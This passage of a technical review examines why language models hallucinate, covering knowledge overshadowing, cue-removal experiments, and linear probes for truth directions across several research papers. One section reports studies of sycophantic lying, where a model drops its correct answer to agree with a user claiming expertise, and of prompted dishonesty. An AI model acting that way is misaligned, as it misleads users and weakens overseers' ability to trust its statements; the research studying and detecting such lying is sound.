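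To measure the role of popularity, they trained models on invented facts, such as events dated to future years, and controlled how often each kind appeared. The models saw the popular kind 10 to 100 times as often as the rare kind. The team then calculated

relative hallucination rate = P(popular answer | rare prompt) / P(popular answer | popular prompt)

A rate of 100% means the model gives the popular answer equally often to both prompts, so the words that distinguish the prompts have no effect. The table shows some of the results.

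| Task and model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times of events, Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Places of events, Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Places of events, GPT-J-6B | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Random token sequences, Llama-2-7B | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100% |

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* turns this pattern into a formula. Its experiments trained models from scratch on random tokens and varied three quantities, one at a time. P is the ratio of popular to rare examples. L is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the length of the distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the prompt from one about a politician, and L is 7. S is the size of the model. The relative hallucination rate R follows

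R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀) and R = γ log(S/S₀)

where the Greek letters and the quantities with a zero are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P, L or S should therefore raise the rate by a fixed number of percentage points.

A rough calculation shows why the ratio matters. If a model used only the shared words and matched the frequencies in its training data, the popular answer would lead by log P in log-odds, which is 2.3 at 10:1 and 4.6 at 100:1. The distinguishing words would have to overcome this lead. The calculation does not explain why the rate itself should follow a straight line, because it applies only to log-odds.

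The earlier fine-tuning results fit the law only loosely. For places in Llama-2-7B, each doubling of the imbalance added a roughly constant 6 to 8 points, but in GPT-J-6B the increase per doubling grew from about 9 points to 24. The law also must fail at high imbalances, because even if the rare words had no effect in this experiment, the popular answer would be no more frequent on the rare prompt than on the popular one.

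Larger models showed more overshadowing in these experiments, but this may not hold more generally, because the models had at most 13 billion parameters and learned from narrow artificial data. On TruthfulQA, where a popular falsehood also competes with a less common truth, larger models used to do worse than smaller ones but now do better, so size alone doesn't determine which association a model follows.

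Sun and colleagues suggest why common triggers become strong. In a simplified model of training, they show that the learning signal for a link is limited by the product of how often its trigger occurs and how far the model's prediction is from the data. A rare trigger therefore produces only small corrections, even when the prediction is badly wrong.

### Strengthening the neglected cue

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the errors while the model was running. To find the neglected words, they first removed one word at a time and treated a word as overshadowed if the predictions hardly changed without it. As with other single removals, a cue can look neglected in this test when another cue backs it up.

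They then gave the neglected words more influence. In simplified form, the corrected score of an answer is

log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without the neglected words)

The subtraction cancels most of the support from the rest of the prompt and leaves the effect of the neglected words. With an imbalance of 100:1, it reduced Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate on questions about times from 70.5% to 52.4%. Repeating the rare condition in the prompt was less reliable. It lowered the rate to 64.5% in this case but raised it in several others.

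If the correct answer ranks first after the subtraction, the neglected words did favour it, but not enough to outweigh the rest of the prompt, so the model had not lost the relevant association altogether. If the correct answer still doesn't rank first, the association may have been absent, or the method may have picked the wrong words.

### Associative and contextual pathways

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucination as a conflict between an associative pathway and a contextual one. The associative pathway relies on words that often occur together in training data, and the contextual one combines the meanings of the words in the prompt. In one example, a model has to interpret "trunk" in a sentence about a forest. The model hallucinates when the usual link from "trunk" to cars outweighs the link from "forest" and "trunk" to trees.

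To trace such conflicts, they combine several methods, including the trigger search of Sun and colleagues and the replacement of hidden states. The result is a network of concepts with weighted links, which they draw for each layer. They summarise it with a single ratio:

contextual strength = total strength of the correct contextual links / total strength of all active links

In one error by a Qwen 3 model, the concept of money began to compete with the correct concept, a river, at layer 15, and the false interpretation had become stable by layer 28. Across the study's data, contextual strength had a correlation of −0.863 with the hallucination rate, so models whose correct links were relatively weak tended to hallucinate more.

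This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that truth requires integration while errors come from simple associations, because the ratio already depends on which links are correct. If the strengths of the links largely determine the output, as Bhatia and colleagues assume, then a small share for the correct links almost amounts to a wrong answer. The correlation would be high even if correct and incorrect answers depended on the same number of cues.

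The ratio also doesn't measure the number of cues. If the correct links have a total strength of 2 and the false ones a total of 3, contextual strength is 0.4, whether there is one false link of strength 3 or three of strength 1. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the two pathways, and they call the distinction a testable hypothesis.

### Whether errors need fewer cues than true answers

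Correct answers plausibly depend on cues that false answers don't need. A correct answer has to meet every condition in the prompt, but a model can give a false answer that meets only some of them. In the Elton John example, the correct completion is Elvis Crespo. Elton John is a more famous singer and his name starts with the right letters, but he was not born in New York.

This argument applies mainly to questions with several conditions and a popular answer that violates one of them. A question about a well-known fact may need far fewer cues. *Romeo and Juliet* is so closely linked to Shakespeare that the title alone would probably produce his name in most questions about the author. The experiment with invented codes shows more clearly that a true answer can come from one association. Some of its 53 wordings contained little more than an entity's name and an arrow, yet the model gave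 the right code every time.

False answers can also depend on several cues. In an example from Bhatia and colleagues, a question about the technology entrepreneur Elon Ganor leads to the answer "Musk". They describe this as the associative pathway taking over, but that pathway starts from both "Elon" and "tech". The Elton John error also draws on two cues, "singer" and "El". As with true answers, it would take removal experiments to determine whether each pair acts as one compound key or as two separate contributions.

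The studies of errors may also make false associations look unusually dominant because of how they select cases. Sun and colleagues searched for triggers only where a model had already hallucinated, so in each case the support for the false answer had been strong enough to outweigh the support for the true one. The same search applied to correct answers might find equally strong triggers.

The overshadowing experiments come closest to comparing the cues behind true and false answers. At a 100:1 imbalance between popular and rare prompts, Llama-2-7B reached a relative hallucination rate of 100% on random token sequences. This means it gave the popular answer as often to the rare prompt, where it was false, as to the popular prompt, where it was true. If the words shared by the two prompts were enough to produce the answer in both cases, as *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* proposes, the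 true answer needed no more cues than the false one.

On the rare prompt, the model gives the correct answer only if the distinguishing words have enough effect to overcome the popular association. The number of cues may therefore depend more on whether an answer is popular than on whether it is true. Popular answers are often true, so a model can answer many ordinary questions correctly by following one strong association, but doing the same on unusual questions can lead it to a wrong answer.

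Sun, Zhang, Liang, Bhatia and their colleagues did not directly compare how many cues true and false answers need. Such a comparison could start with questions that a model answers correctly under some wordings but not others. For each answer, the experimenter would find the smallest set of words that keeps it ranked above every serious alternative, then test whether those words contribute separately or only together. The true and false answers would have to be equally common in the training data and outrank their alternatives by similar margins. Otherwise, a difference in the number of cues could reflect how common the answers are or how confident the model is, rather than whether the answers are true.

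## Whether hidden states carry one signal of truth or several

Hidden states often differ between true and false answers. A probe, a simple classifier trained on these states, can use the difference to judge which answers are true. Most of the probes below are linear, which means that they compute

score = w · (h − m)

Here h is the hidden state, m is the average hidden state in the training data, and w is a vector that training adjusts until true answers get positive scores and false answers get negative scores. Researchers call w a truth direction, and they disagree about whether a model has one such direction or several.

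The number of signals of truth in the hidden states can differ from the number of cues that produce an answer, because a probe usually reads the hidden states after the model has written its answer. A single association might lead a model to write "Italy" when asked where the Colosseum is. The hidden states may then contain information that Italy fits the Colosseum, that the name is familiar and that the sentence resembles an encyclopaedia entry, and a probe could use any of these. In another case, twenty attention heads might each add a little to the score of "Italy", while a probe finds only one direction that separates answers that fit from those that don't.

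### Signals from the question and from the answer

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied where the information that a probe uses comes from. They had 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters answer questions from four datasets, and trained probes to detect the false answers. They also had GPT-4o mark the most important words in each question and answer. For example, these are "South Carolina" and "capital" in the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", and "Columbia" in the answer.

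They started with saliency, an estimate of how much an attention weight affects the probe's error:

saliency = |attention weight × rate at which the probe's loss changes with that weight|

The values for attention from the answer's key words to the question's key words formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. Luo and colleagues took this as a first sign that only some verdicts depend on the question.

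However, saliency also depends on the probe's confidence. With the loss they used, every saliency value contains the factor |p − z|, where p is the probe's probability that the answer is false, and z is 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one. The factor is 0.01 when the probe is right with 99% confidence and 0.4 when it is right with 60% confidence. Some answers may therefore be in the cluster near zero just because they were easy for the probe to classify.

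In the next experiment, the team kept the written answer fixed and blocked attention from all later tokens to the question's key words, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They called an answer question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. The probe's probabilities shifted substantially in the question-anchored group and hardly at all in the other. Blocking attention to random words in the question had much less effect.

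They then replaced the question's key words with those of another question, so that a true answer no longer matched the question. The probe's prediction changed far more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. They also removed the question and gave the model only the answer. The probe's probabilities again changed substantially for question-anchored answers and stayed about the same for answer-anchored ones.

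An answer alone can indicate whether it is true. Its style may help, since surface features separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA. The answer may also repeat the content of the question. In the South Carolina example, the full answer, that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House, names both the city and the state, so a probe could detect whether they match without access to the question. Some answer-anchored verdicts may therefore depend on the same kind of match as question-anchored ones.

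### How far apart the two groups are

A verdict changes when the probe's probability crosses 0.5. An answer whose probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45 therefore counts as question-anchored, while one whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as answer-anchored, despite a change four times as large. Such cases can't be very common, since probabilities in the answer-anchored group hardly changed on average, but they make the division between the groups less clear.

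Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned more popular people and things. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from the question when the model knows the fact, and from patterns in the answer when it doesn't. But the way they formed the groups could also produce this result. If hiding the question makes the probe judge most answers false, the answers whose judgment changes would mainly be ones it first judged true, and most of those would be correct. One could check for this by comparing the two groups separately among answers the probe first judged true and among those it first judged false.

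Another probe used the unaltered hidden states to predict which group an answer belonged to, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93. The team calls this self-awareness, though it requires only that the hidden states contain information about how the blocking will affect the earlier probe's output. They used the prediction to build two better detectors. One combines two specialised probes and gives more weight to the one trained on the predicted group. The other strengthens or weakens the attention from the answer to the question before applying the probe. The table gives averages over the four datasets for Llama-3-8B.

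| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One ordinary probe | 0.797 |
| Two ordinary probes combined | 0.809 |
| Two specialised probes, random weighting | 0.728 |
| Two specialised probes, weighted by predicted group | 0.833 |
| Adjusted attention | 0.860 |

The specialised probes did well only when the weighting matched them to the answers they were specialised for, which suggests that the two groups need different classifiers. Adjusting the attention gave a larger gain, but it also trained extra parameters in every layer. The comparison doesn't include a version that trains those parameters without using the predicted group, so it is unclear how much the distinction between groups contributed to the gain.

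Several kinds of information therefore help reveal whether an answer is true, but this isn't evidence that several cues produced the answer. The study also assigns each answer to one group, so it doesn't test whether the two signals add up for a single answer. And because the study blocked "South Carolina" and "capital" together, the model could be using the subject and the relation as one compound key or as two separate cues. A more direct test would block them separately when the model chooses the first word of its answer.

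### The same association behind true and false answers

A link between question-anchored signals and known facts means probes may detect recall rather than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text. In the paper's example, this association gives a true answer if the prompt asks where he studied and a false one if it asks where he was born.

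LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B each answered 12,293 factual prompts. For every answer, the researchers blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. They called a false answer an associated error if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated error otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

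Existing detectors separated LLaMA's unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong and answer the rest. It learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones. The researchers conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true.

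Information flows from the subject in a similar way for associated errors and correct answers, which is expected because the team used attention to define the groups. Other measurements depend less on that definition. The subject's hidden states had about the same vector length for associated errors as for correct answers, but were up to about 5% shorter for unassociated errors. Associated errors made up 14% of answers for the most popular group of subjects and 1% for the least popular.

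This supports the idea that a strong association with the subject can lead to either a true or a false answer. It is weaker evidence that the subject alone determines the answer, because Cheang and colleagues did not block the relation to see what it contributes.

### How a general signal can grow out of single associations

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one explanation for why a single direction might separate true from false statements about many subjects, even if models learn facts one at a time. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that can tell whether one statement is true can then predict the next one better.

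They tested this with artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and another attribute. "Colosseum Italy Alhambra Spain" would be an example. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the first pair is true reduces the average loss on the last token by

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

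This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The gain from a truth signal can therefore be small compared with the gain from learning the facts themselves.

In the simplest version, the model has one layer and one head, which attends equally to all available tokens. It learns to turn the tokens of the first pair into opposite contributions. Roughly, "Colosseum" adds a vector for Italy and subtracts one for the Colosseum, while "Italy" adds the vector for the Colosseum and subtracts the one for Italy. If all four contributions have a length of 1 and are otherwise perpendicular, then

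- after "Colosseum Italy", the sum is zero
- after "Colosseum Spain", the sum is Italy − Colosseum + Alhambra − Spain, which has a length of 2.

The normalisation step then rescales the whole hidden state to a fixed length, say 1. Suppose that the rest of the state, which includes the prediction for the second attribute, has a length of 1 before rescaling and is perpendicular to this sum. After rescaling, its length is still 1 if the first pair was true, but only 1/√5, or about 0.45, if it was false. The model therefore predicts the second attribute more confidently after a true statement.

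Normalisation also lets a linear probe detect the signal. Before normalisation, the leftovers from false pairs point in many directions around the true ones, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no plane separates the two groups. After normalisation, the parts that all sequences share are larger when the pair is true, so a plane can separate the groups by the size of those parts.

In this model, a single memorised association links each subject to its attribute, yet the resulting truth signal applies to all subjects. A general truth direction is therefore compatible with the single-association account, but doesn't favour it, because a model could just as well compare the observed attribute with a prediction built from several cues.

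The team also trained a version in which the embeddings and the attention could change, with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the truth signal emerged only after about 7,500, and abruptly. Around the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the correct attribute after a false pair. A probe on the hidden states before normalisation did no better than guessing. When all training sequences were true, no truth signal appeared in this version. Small transformers trained on ordinary factual sentences also memorised first and separated true from false later, but each learned only one relation at a time, so the experiment did not test whether the signal carries over between relations.

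The assumption that falsehoods cluster has less support. In a collection of news articles, two events labelled as certainly false were about twice as likely to appear in the same article as they would be by chance. But the labels describe whether an event took place, so an accurate report that a strike did not happen would count as false.

Llama3-8B nevertheless behaved as the assumption predicts. When it completed sentences about which language someone speaks, the typical probability of the right answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The team then computed the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements and added three times this difference at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences.

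The preceding sentences were about other facts, so their truthfulness was another cue for the answer. This does not mean that Llama3-8B computes truth by the same cancellation, and Ravfogel and colleagues think real language models are unlikely to use exactly the same mechanism as their small one.

### Where truth probes transfer and where they fail

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) made an early argument for several signals. Its probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 on five datasets when they read the last token of the exact answer, but they often did poorly on datasets they had not been trained on. The paper describes the signals as skill-specific, meaning a probe transfers mainly between tasks that require similar skills.

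Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a probe's poor transfer between kinds of statement doesn't rule out a general truth signal, because training on one kind may fail to find it. They propose that models have both general and specific truth directions. To test this, they used statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or by ethical standards. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these types transferred well to the others.

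The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lying, a model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the second, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as a lie because it isn't what the user expects.

In that second case, the labels are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly should score close to 0, not 0.5. A probe trained on these reversed labels scored only 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it seems to have learned literal truth partly with the opposite sign. The failures on lying may therefore reflect the difference between truth and honesty more than the number of truth signals.

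A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, but this doesn't prove that the model has one underlying signal. Suppose one type of truth raises the first coordinate of the hidden state and another raises the second. A probe that adds the two coordinates could work for both types, even though the model stores them separately.

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all types, removed its truth direction from the hidden states, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions each worked well across the datasets. After removing these and other directions that several types shared, they could still train probes that were accurate on one type but close to chance on the rest. This is good evidence for signals specific to single types, but the broad directions could still be mixtures of narrower ones.

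The researchers also tested whether the directions affect which answer a model prefers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they shifted the output of one feed-forward component along each direction and measured the log-odds of the right answer against a wrong one of the same type, over 1,024 factual questions. Specific directions raised the log-odds by 0.05 on average, which is about a 5% increase in the odds, while the general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07. The shifts had hardly any effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer.

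The general direction can thus help a probe recognise true answers without helping the model choose them. Ravfogel and colleagues had more success with steering, but their direction seems to have come from statements of the same kind as the test sentences, which makes it closer to a specific direction.

The apparent number of truth directions also depends on the layer probed and the wording of the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Probes in layers 4 to 10 worked almost perfectly on such statements but got negated ones almost entirely the wrong way round. Probes in the middle layers worked on both. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before simple statements made the truth directions almost perpendicular to those found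 without it.

Probes also transferred poorly when the truth of a statement depended on several facts. One task used claims about how many cities in a list of five were in Germany, for example. A probe trained on similar claims about two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. The hidden states therefore contained information about the truth of the five-city claims, but largely along a different direction from the one the two-city probe had learned.

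This could mean that the model has different representations for the result of combining facts and the result of a simple lookup. But the longer lists also produce longer statements, and Poulis and colleagues did not check how well the model answers such questions. Even if the difference is real, it concerns statements that require several facts, while the integration account is about several cues for the same fact.

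### Right and wrong answers forced on a model

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026), the evidence comes from matched pairs of supplied answers. Marín wrote 300 queries about transport, medicine and finance and gave four models each query followed by a right or a wrong token. After a question about which number to dial for an ambulance in the US, for example, the model read either "911" or "999". At each layer, Marín converted the hidden state at the last token into logits and computed

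commitment = exp(logit of right token) / (exp(logit of right token) + exp(logit of wrong token))

A value of 0.5 means the state favours neither token. After a wrong answer, the average fell to 0.08 in LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B and to 0.32 in StableLM-2 1.6B, but stayed at 0.50 in Qwen2 1.5B. Marín interprets the low values as active suppression of the right answer, possibly because the retrieved fact conflicts with the token the model has just read.

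But after a right answer, the commitment rose to between 0.77 and 0.90. Whether the answer was right or wrong, the hidden state came to favour the token the model had just read, so one could use the same measure to claim that models suppress wrong answers. Marín also notes that the pattern resembles confirmation bias, which describes it better than the title's rejection of wrong answers. Marín acknowledges that the measurements, which come after the answer, show how a model processes an answer and not how it chooses one.

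The right and wrong versions also moved the hidden states about equally far but in different directions. Only part of this separation can be due to factual knowledge, because the paths also separated on neutral queries, where the choice of token did not depend on such knowledge. In LLaMA-2, the lowest cosine similarity between the two paths was 0.49 for queries that required a specific fact and 0.59 for neutral ones. Marín takes the pattern to be characteristic of factual processing, but reading any two different tokens should send the hidden state in different directions.

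Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile with the method. At the embedding layer, before any attention, the right and wrong answers shifted the state in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1.00. Two different answer tokens should have different embeddings, so the last position may have held the same token in both versions. For Qwen2, the probe had only one valid layer, but this may reflect a failed measurement rather than a lack of ability in the model.

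Marín wrote this preprint alone. That is no reason to dismiss the result, but such inconsistencies are more of a concern without co-authors to check the code and measurements. Marín suggests that the effects appear between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters, but concedes that Qwen2's design could also explain its result. A general threshold at that size is doubtful anyway, because Luo and colleagues' ordinary probe detected false answers in Llama-3.2-1B, an even smaller model, with an AUROC of 0.94 on one dataset.
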